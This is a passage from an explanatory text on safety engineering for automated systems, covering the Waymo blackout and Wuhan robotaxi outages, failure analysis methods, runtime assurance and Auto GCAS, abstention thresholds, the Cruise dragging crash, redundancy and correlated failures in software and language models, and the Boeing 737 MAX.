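| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that blocks the way |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
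| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo vehicle and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a building fire, and a Waymo vehicle blocks one of their units |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher who called Waymo about the blocked unit is still on hold |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about Waymo vehicles |

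Waymo acknowledges that vehicles waiting for answers stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Its fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a vehicle could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the vehicle eventually continued by itself. People had to retrieve the others, 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The 829 vehicles averaged about two such stops each, so the SFCTA appears to confuse stops with vehicles when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

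Waymo objects to treating all 1,593 stops as a measure of its effect on traffic. It says some had other causes, such as erratic driving by other people, a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. It also says only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the vehicle really needed remote assistance. Its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently succeeded.

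This objection is plausible, but the causes are hard to separate. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis blocked others. A Waymo vehicle queued behind another that was waiting for an answer would have stopped because of congestion, but the dark signal would still have been the underlying cause. Waymo's filing does not include the number of stops in each category.

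The 96% figure also doesn't measure how long the stops lasted, so a vehicle that moved off after two and a half minutes counts the same as one that moved off after forty. Waymo treats the detailed records as confidential, and the city has asked the regulator to release them. At a hearing in early January, the company declined to disclose even the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It published the total voluntarily at the end of that month.

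The city's records are also incomplete, in its case because staff were busy with the emergency. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with 507 on an average day. SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport, including one transit vehicle that was delayed by 41 minutes. First responders recorded moving stopped vehicles in at least four incidents, whereas Waymo knew of two. The city says it cannot reliably separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut.

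Dispatchers also had trouble reaching anyone at Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders and spent most of the total 2 hours and 36 minutes on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. In June 2025, the city's dispatchers had made five calls during another emergency without getting effective help. At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo representative conceded that "we did not perform well in that regard", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

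### Why the queue grew so quickly

Queueing arithmetic shows how a service with plenty of staff can break down within minutes. Suppose a company has 800 vehicles and 40 remote agents, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. After each answer, a vehicle drives for a time *t* before it needs help again. If no vehicle ever had to wait for a free agent, then with *t* in minutes:

agents needed = 800 × 0.5 ÷ (*t* + 0.5)

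On an ordinary day, with one request an hour from each vehicle, the company needs 400 ÷ 60.5, or about 7 agents. Its 40 agents are idle most of the time, and nearly every request gets an answer in 30 seconds.

Then the power fails, and each vehicle needs help after every three minutes of driving. The company now needs about 114 agents (400 ÷ 3.5) but has only 40. They can give 80 answers a minute, so each of the 800 vehicles gets one every ten minutes on average. A vehicle drives for three of those minutes and waits for the other seven, so about 560 vehicles are standing still at any moment.

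| Driving time between requests | Agents needed | Average response with 40 agents | Vehicles waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | about 7 | 30 seconds | about 7 |
| 20 minutes | about 20 | 30 seconds | about 20 |
| 5 minutes | about 73 | 5 minutes | about 400 |
| 3 minutes | about 114 | 7 minutes | about 560 |
| 1 minute | about 267 | 9 minutes | about 720 |

Response times give little warning of overload. Demand can triple from its usual level without visibly affecting them, because there are still enough agents. Once vehicles need help more often than about every nine and a half minutes, the agents can't keep up, and any further increase in demand lengthens the wait.

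These figures are invented, and they leave out some things that would change the result in practice. Real vehicles often resolve a question before an agent answers, which shortens the queue. But a vehicle that receives permission to cross may be blocked by another vehicle, and it may have to ask again by the time the road clears. If a quarter of the answers were wasted this way, the average response time in the three-minute case would rise from 7 minutes to more than 10. Smith suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests may cause further delays, although he labels this as speculation about Waymo.

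The company could cut the average response to two minutes by doubling its staff to 80 or by halving the time per answer. With only 40 agents, it could serve 280 vehicles without a queue, so it would have to take 520 off the road. This works best if it starts before a queue forms, because it takes time and vehicles returning to the depot also have to cross dark junctions. The delay may be one reason why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available vehicles if necessary.

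A company that bases its staffing on ordinary days assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another. If each of 800 vehicles makes one independent request an hour, about 13 requests arrive in a typical minute, and the number would almost never reach the 80 that the agents can handle. In a blackout, however, hundreds of vehicles meet the same problem at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Remote help staffed for independent requests therefore fails when one event triggers them all, even if it has six times the capacity needed in a typical minute.

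### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its vehicles more context so they send fewer confirmation requests at dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests also triggers an internal alert so staff can respond sooner. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. According to the SFCTA, Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing problems.

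In the queue above, reducing requests would help more than adding any realistic number of agents. If the blackout software let vehicles drive for 20 minutes between requests instead of three, 20 agents would be enough. Vehicles would then cross more dark junctions without an agent's confirmation, so the change is an improvement only if they cross them safely. Waymo says its vehicles did so in the vast majority of cases during the blackout, but it has not published a separate safety analysis of unconfirmed crossings.

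The software also addresses one particular trigger, dark traffic signals, and the internal alert responds to requests about them. An earthquake, a flood or a large evacuation would present the vehicles with different problems. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would have enough capacity to ensure better response times.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Three months after the San Francisco blackout, at about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan, China, began to report that robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu had stopped in the road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" for stopping more than 100 vehicles and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their vehicle had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road,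 with traffic passing on both sides.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger who saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached customer service within seconds and was told to get out. The Chinese news site ifeng reports in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that another passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police arrived, and that cars coming from behind ran into some of the stopped vehicles.

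According to the same article, the vehicles stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers. Baidu had not published the cause or its corrections by early September, so this explanation remains unconfirmed. China allowed robotaxis to operate again in July after suspending authorisation for several months, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*. Baidu's service in Wuhan returned in August, but only in some outer districts.

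If the reported cause is right, more remote agents would not have helped, because the vehicles had lost their connection to the agents. In San Francisco, the connection worked but the agents were too busy. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, covers both situations. According to ifeng, it would require an automated vehicle to respond sensibly using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

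## Safe states and fallback systems

When an automated vehicle loses contact with its remote agents, its own software has to bring it to a safe state, a condition in which further harm is unlikely. Designers have to choose that state in advance, after working out how the system might fail.

### Finding out what could go wrong

Suppose a hospital uses the CT program from the earlier examples to sort the radiologists' queue. The program checks each head scan as it arrives and moves those with suspected bleeds to the front.

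Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. The analyst lists the ways each part could fail, works out the effects, and rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Traditional FMEA multiplies the three ratings and deals with the highest products first. With invented ratings, part of the list for the triage tool might look like this:

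| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks a bleed low | The patient waits at the back of the queue | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| Ranks many normal scans high | Real bleeds wait behind them | 6 | 6 | 3 | 108 |
| Attaches a result to the wrong patient | A patient with a bleed waits, and nobody knows why | 10 | 1 | 7 | 70 |
| Returns no result | The scan keeps its place by time of arrival | 5 | 5 | 2 | 50 |

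Mixing up patients is the most severe failure, but it ranks third because it is rare. The car industry's 2019 FMEA handbook replaced the multiplied score with a priority table that gives the most weight to severity, which better suits rare, high-impact failures.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from one bad outcome back to its causes. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate if the outcome needs all of them, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. CMU's *Design for Robustness* (2024), a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, defines a minimal cut set as a combination of basic events that guarantees the outcome and from which no event can be removed. If the outcome is that a patient with a bleed waits more than an hour, the tree might contain three such sets, again with invented probabilities:

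- the program ranks the scan low (5%) and the ordinary queue is longer than an hour (20%): 1%
- the scan gets stuck in transfer (0.2%) and nobody asks about it (50%): 0.1%
- the viewing system is down for more than an hour: 0.05%

The total is about 1.15%, and the first set accounts for almost nine-tenths of it. The hospital could therefore halve that part of the risk without changing the program, by hiring enough radiologists to make long queues half as common. The multiplication assumes that the program's mistakes are independent of the length of the queue. CMU also warns that no tree is complete, because analysts will always overlook some events.

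System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the engineer Nancy Leveson, can identify ways an accident could happen even if no part breaks. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the analyst considers whether harm could follow if the controller omits it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or too late.

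In the hospital, one control action is to move a scan to the front of the queue. Radiologists who rely on the program may start to treat an unflagged scan as probably normal and leave it until the end of the shift. If the program then crashes, no scan gets a flag, and the screen looks the same as on a night with no urgent scans. The FMEA rated a missing result as the mildest failure because the scan would keep its place in the queue. STPA shows that it could be one of the most dangerous, because radiologists may no longer read unflagged scans in queue order.

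According to CMU, a Lufthansa aircraft ran off a wet runway in 1993 after its software overrode the pilot's attempt to brake with reverse thrust. The software allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning, and on the wet runway they were not. The software met its specification, but the designers had wrongly assumed that the wheels would always turn on the ground.

### Stopping, continuing or doing less

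Once designers know what could fail, they have to decide what the system should do afterwards.

| Design | After a fault | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system stops working and enters a safe state | A safe state exists, and the system can still reach it in time |
| Fail-operational | The system continues to provide its full function | A second means of providing the function can take over quickly enough |
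| Graceful degradation | The system continues with reduced function | The reduced function is still safe, and the system can tell what it has lost |

A lift can usually fail safe by stopping with its doors closed, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Its essential controls therefore have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a circle that keeps it clear of obstacles. This is safe only while the fuel lasts, so it gives the crew or the software time to solve the problem, but the aircraft still has to land.

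A system can use several of these designs in turn. In an example from CMU, a self-driving car that loses one of its sensors keeps a greater distance from the vehicle ahead, and shuts down if too many others fail.

For the triage tool, the obvious fallback is to sort scans by time of arrival and display a prominent message that the ranking is switched off. The message addresses Bainbridge's objection that graceful degradation hides faults from operators. But sorting by arrival is a safe state only if the hospital has enough radiologists to work through the queue without the tool. A hospital that reduces its staff after buying the tool may lose its fallback without noticing.

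### How runtime assurance works

Some systems use parts that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle. Runtime assurance limits the harm such a part can do. It has four elements:

1. A complex controller does the job in normal conditions.
2. A monitor compares the system's state, and often the controller's next command, with a safety limit.
3. A simpler backup controller, which engineers have verified, can keep the system within the limit.
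4. A switching rule determines when the backup takes over and when it returns control.

The Boeing 777 uses a version of this arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), its main controller is complex and highly optimised, while a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

The switch to the fallback has to happen before the system reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It has not hit anything, but no brakes could prevent the crash. They distinguish the "constraint set", the states in which the system has not broken a rule, from the "safe set", the states from which it can avoid ever breaking one. The monitor has to keep the system inside the safe set.

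For a car that drives straight at an obstacle, with speed *v*, distance *d* and braking deceleration *a*, the safe set consists of all states in which

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 400 ÷ 12, or about 33 metres, to stop. But a monitor that waited until the obstacle was 33 metres away would switch too late. Suppose that 0.4 seconds can pass before the brakes take effect, that the complex controller is accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time, and that the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 metres. Then:

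- distance covered before the brakes take effect: 8.2 m
- stopping distance from the new speed of 21.2 m/s: 37.5 m
- allowance for sensor error: 2 m

The backup has to take over at about 48 metres. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only half the deceleration, the distance increases to about 85 metres. The designer must either measure the grip of the road or always assume the worst, which will often make the car brake unnecessarily.

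Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, but this becomes impractical for complicated systems. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup taking over now, and switch to it while the simulated manoeuvre still succeeds. This handles changing surroundings better, but predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

If the complex controller regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may steer straight back towards danger, and the system may switch rapidly between the complex controller and the backup. Some designs therefore keep the backup in control until it has completed a set manoeuvre or a person has checked the system. Others, instead of switching fully to a backup, change the complex controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe.

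The main advantage is that engineers need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch. They can replace the complex controller without repeating that work, and its complexity does not make the work harder. Hobbs and colleagues still want some independent confidence in the complex controller. They also point out that the guarantee holds only for the mathematical model of the system, so it fails if the real system behaves very differently.

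### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies runtime assurance to a human pilot. The pilot fills the role of the complex controller, and conventional software acts as monitor and backup. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning.

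The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The trigger depends on the time to impact. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that a trigger set to a fixed altitude could start the recovery too late in a fast, steep dive.

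In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He could not respond to the cockpit warnings or to his instructor, who was shouting at him over the radio to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took control and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

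Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting collisions last makes sense because the system protects pilots only if they leave it on, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Pilots can also override a recovery. The software does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

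The designers made "do not interfere" measurable by counting a recovery as a nuisance if it starts before an alert pilot would have acted. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground from many angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, researchers set the limit at 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. The software therefore has 1.5 seconds in which to start a recovery that is neither a nuisance nor too late. At the student's rate of descent, the aircraft would have fallen more than 1,350 feet in that time.

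In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary credited Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and was announcing its sale to the Israeli Air Force. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the same total, counted from late 2014, when the system entered service.

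Counting saves takes some judgement. The F-22 fighter has a different version of the system, which the Air Force Safety Center credits with three saves. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that Lockheed Martin is certain of only one. In one of the disputed cases, a warning sounded and the pilot recovered before the software took over, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022).

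A count of saves also leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. The laboratory developed the system, and its page does not show how it arrived at that figure. Still, some individual saves are strong evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it.

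### Where harm has no measurable boundary

Auto GCAS works because its designers can measure the height of the ground, predict the aircraft's path and rely on one manoeuvre that nearly always helps. Medical advice from a language model usually meets none of these conditions. The same advice about a painkiller may help one patient and injure another who has kidney disease, and the model may have no information about which patient is asking. The harm may appear weeks later. There is also no universal fallback, since refusing to answer can hurt someone who needed to hear that their symptoms were an emergency.

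Some medical functions have a measurable safety limit. An insulin pump can suspend delivery when a sensor predicts that the patient's blood sugar will fall too low. Prescribing software can reject a dose above a set maximum or a drug that conflicts with a recorded allergy. These checks catch only the errors that someone has written a rule for, so a prescription for the wrong drug at a normal dose would pass.

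A second language model can review the advice, as Anthropic's classifier reviews agents' commands, and may catch many mistakes. But engineers cannot verify this model the way they can verify a braking rule, so it reduces the risk without guaranteeing a limit.

### Declining to answer

If nobody can define where harm begins, a system can instead act only when it is likely to be right. Otherwise, it can abstain by giving no answer or defer by passing the case to a person. Both options usually depend on a confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct.

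The threshold should depend on the cost of a mistake. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *k* and a deferral counts as 0, the system should answer only when its confidence *p* satisfies

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k* > 0, or *p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident, and otherwise defer. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 99%. The threshold should be lower if deferring also does harm, for instance by making a patient wait.

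A higher threshold also gives people more work. The table shows invented but plausible results for a program that classifies 10,000 scans.

| Confidence required | Scans passed to a person | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 452 of 10,000 (4.5%) |
| 80% | 8% | 202 of 9,200 (2.2%) |
| 95% | 20% | 62 of 8,000 (0.8%) |
| 99% | 40% | 12 of 6,000 (0.2%) |

Deferring the first 8% of scans removes 250 errors, while deferring the last 20% removes only 50. The program made the remaining 12 errors with more than 99% confidence. If the people who receive the deferred scans cannot keep up, the hospital has the same problem as a robotaxi company with too few remote agents.

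Language models also differ in how readily they abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard tests encourage guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". In an accompanying article, OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. One declined 52% of the questions and answered 26% wrongly, while an older model declined 1% and answered 75% wrongly. They were correct about equally often, on 22% and 24% of questions respectively. By abstaining more, the newer model made about two-thirds fewer errors, but more than half of its answers were still wrong.

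*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions they should not have answered directly, such as those with a false premise or missing necessary information. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that making a model better at solving problems does not automatically make it better at recognising its limits.

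Confidence scores are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, which are a likely source of rare failures. A program trained to choose between "bleed" and "no bleed" divides 100% between those two answers, even when given a scan of a knee. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that a common type of neural network gives almost 100% confidence to nearly any input far enough from its training data. A system that refers only low-confidence cases to a person will not refer these.

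Designers can add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, although it may also miss some. A simpler protection is to check basic facts about the input. For example, a scan's file normally records the make of scanner and the part of the body, so conventional software can defer every scan from a scanner on which the hospital has not tested the program. This gives the program a measurable boundary, but one based on how familiar the input is rather than how much harm an error could cause.

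Another option is to let the risk score determine how much human review a case gets, while always requiring some. In the Swedish breast screening trial, at least one radiologist read every examination, so a radiologist could still find a cancer in an examination that the software had scored as low risk.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, based on two reports that Cruise had commissioned. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

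| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane, and immediate braking would still avoid her |
| −0.25 | The software commands the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
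| 5.8 | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The software's reaction to the slipping wheel limited the harm, since the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. But the software was reacting to a problem with the car's motion and never recognised that someone was underneath.

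Cruise had designed the pull-over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Leaving the traffic lane makes sense after a side impact from another car, but with a person underneath, the vehicle should have stayed where it was. The software could not tell the two situations apart. It had lost track of the pedestrian just before the collision. Her legs were visible to one camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

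In STPA terms, the car took a normally safe control action in the wrong circumstances. An FMEA of the pull-over might have considered the manoeuvre failing, but here the manoeuvre caused harm by working as designed. The car was in a safer state when it first stopped, but it moved again after a twentieth of a second.

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that Cruise could have avoided the dragging if the car had waited for remote staff to confirm that it could move. The wait would have been short, since staff connected within five seconds. Koopman suspects that Cruise may have favoured quick movement because the city had criticised its cars for blocking traffic.

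That criticism had a basis, since a stationary Waymo vehicle later delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout. A car that stops in the middle lane of a fast road also puts its passengers at risk from the traffic behind. But on a street with a 25 mph limit, a short wait after hitting something unidentified mostly just delays other drivers a little. The rule for whether to stay or pull over therefore has to depend on the road and on what the car may have hit. If the software cannot tell what the car has hit, the Cruise case is a reason to stay still until a person has looked, unless the car's position is immediately dangerous.

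## Redundancy and shared causes of failure

Waiting for a remote agent would have given the Cruise car a second layer of protection. Engineers add such layers, as in the defence in depth used in nuclear plants, because no single safeguard catches everything. The simplest form is redundancy, in which two or more safeguards do the same job so that one can fail without causing harm. A second safeguard adds less protection the more often it fails in the same cases as the first.

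### The product rule and the beta factor

Suppose the hospital's CT program misses 1% of bleeds, and a second program that checks the same scans also misses 1%. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss a given bleed is the product of the two:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

A third such program would reduce this to 1 in a million. The product rule makes redundancy attractive, since a few mediocre safeguards seem to combine into an excellent one. But the rule holds only if the programs fail independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss a bleed when the first has missed it. If both have trouble with small bleeds close to the skull, the rule underestimates how often they will miss the same bleed.

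In its handbook for risk analysts, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes a simple correction called the beta-factor model. It divides the failure probability *Q* of each component into an independent part, (1 − β)*Q*, and a part with a shared cause, β*Q*. It assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group at once. For two safeguards:

P(both fail) = β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]²

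If two programs each miss 1% of bleeds and 10% of those misses have a shared cause, both will miss about 1.1 in 1,000 bleeds (0.001 + 0.009²). That is about eleven times the 1 in 10,000 that the product rule predicts.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Bleeds missed by two programs, per million | Bleeds missed by three programs, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 198 | 101 |
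| 10% | 1,081 | 1,001 |
| 50% | 5,025 | 5,000 |

With a β of 10%, adding a third program prevents only 80 of the 1,081 misses that occur with two. If the hospital instead halved β, two programs would miss only about 590.

The model is crude because real causes often disable some components and spare others. According to the NRC, analysts therefore usually prefer a more detailed version. If a cause that disables two programs also disables the third half the time, that version gives about 500 misses per million for three programs.

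*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates rates of shared failure from US nuclear plant records. When a motor-driven pump in a group of two failed to start, a shared cause disabled both pumps in about 1.1% of cases. The figure was about 3.5% for environmental causes, such as extreme temperatures or debris. A β of 10% would therefore be pessimistic for these pumps, but engineers have spent decades finding and removing their shared weaknesses. Software and AI models have had much higher rates of shared failure.

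### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Redundancy works well against wear because two parts seldom wear out at the same moment. Software instead fails because of mistakes in its design, and an identical copy contains the same mistakes. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write several programs from one specification, and a voting algorithm selects each output.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed for each program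 so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took the observed failure rate of each program, *p*₁ to *p*₂₇, and calculated how often two or more should fail on the same input by chance:

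- probability that none fails: *P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)
- probability that exactly one fails: *P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)]
- probability that two or more fail: 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

If the programs failed independently, a million inputs should produce about 127 coincident failures, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about ten times as many and 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

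About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision of these programs. Other programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and overlooked one of the two ways this can happen. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places without talking to each other.

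The experiment had only one task, the programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the product rule suggests, not that it is useless. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Shape of Code, later studies confirmed that programmers share faults, though to varying degrees.

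In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. In the most common shared mistake, the agents calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

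Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the first average, and any two better programs can outvote it. About 68% of the groups never failed. The others averaged about 416 failures each and never had more than 419, so voting had removed the unusual errors but probably left the same shared mistake in nearly all of these groups.

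### Language models that check one another

Organisations increasingly use one language model to check another, or ask several and take the majority answer. Both methods are much weaker if the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Better models may therefore make redundancy less effective, although they also make fewer mistakes.

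Comparing two models' answers catches fewer errors when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model gets 10% of questions wrong, each question has three wrong options, and a person checks only the questions on which the models disagree. If the mistakes were independent, both models would choose the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓, or 0.33% of questions. If instead the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and the two give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, they will choose the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3% of questions. The comparison then misses 30% of the first model's errors instead of about 3%.

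Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An organisation that uses one model to measure another's error rate should therefore check a sample against answers that people have verified.

Voting has produced mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote may also have done worse because weak models counted as much as strong ones. But on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, so all 15 can have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. A law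 firm that had a person review every question on which the models disagreed would miss few errors on such questions, though the person might have to review a great many of them.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They compared the gain from voting with the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the possible gain, but only 24% when the same model had written all five. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, so voting may help less against rare failures, which often involve unusual inputs.

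### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing left out redundancy where the 737 MAX needed it. It had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS could act on data from only one.

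A sensor supplied false data on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and another did the same on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that investigators found the MCAS software then forced each plane into repeated dives until the pilots could no longer recover. The crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had expected pilots to cope with a malfunction, in effect treating them as the second safeguard. But a US House of Representatives committee concluded that pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed, and that Boeing had not classified it as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn closer scrutiny from the FAA, according to the trade publication AirInsight. During development in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation (Fortune, 2020). Airline pilots who had never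 heard of the system were unlikely to respond faster.

The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, earlier investigations had already reached the same finding about the single sensor.

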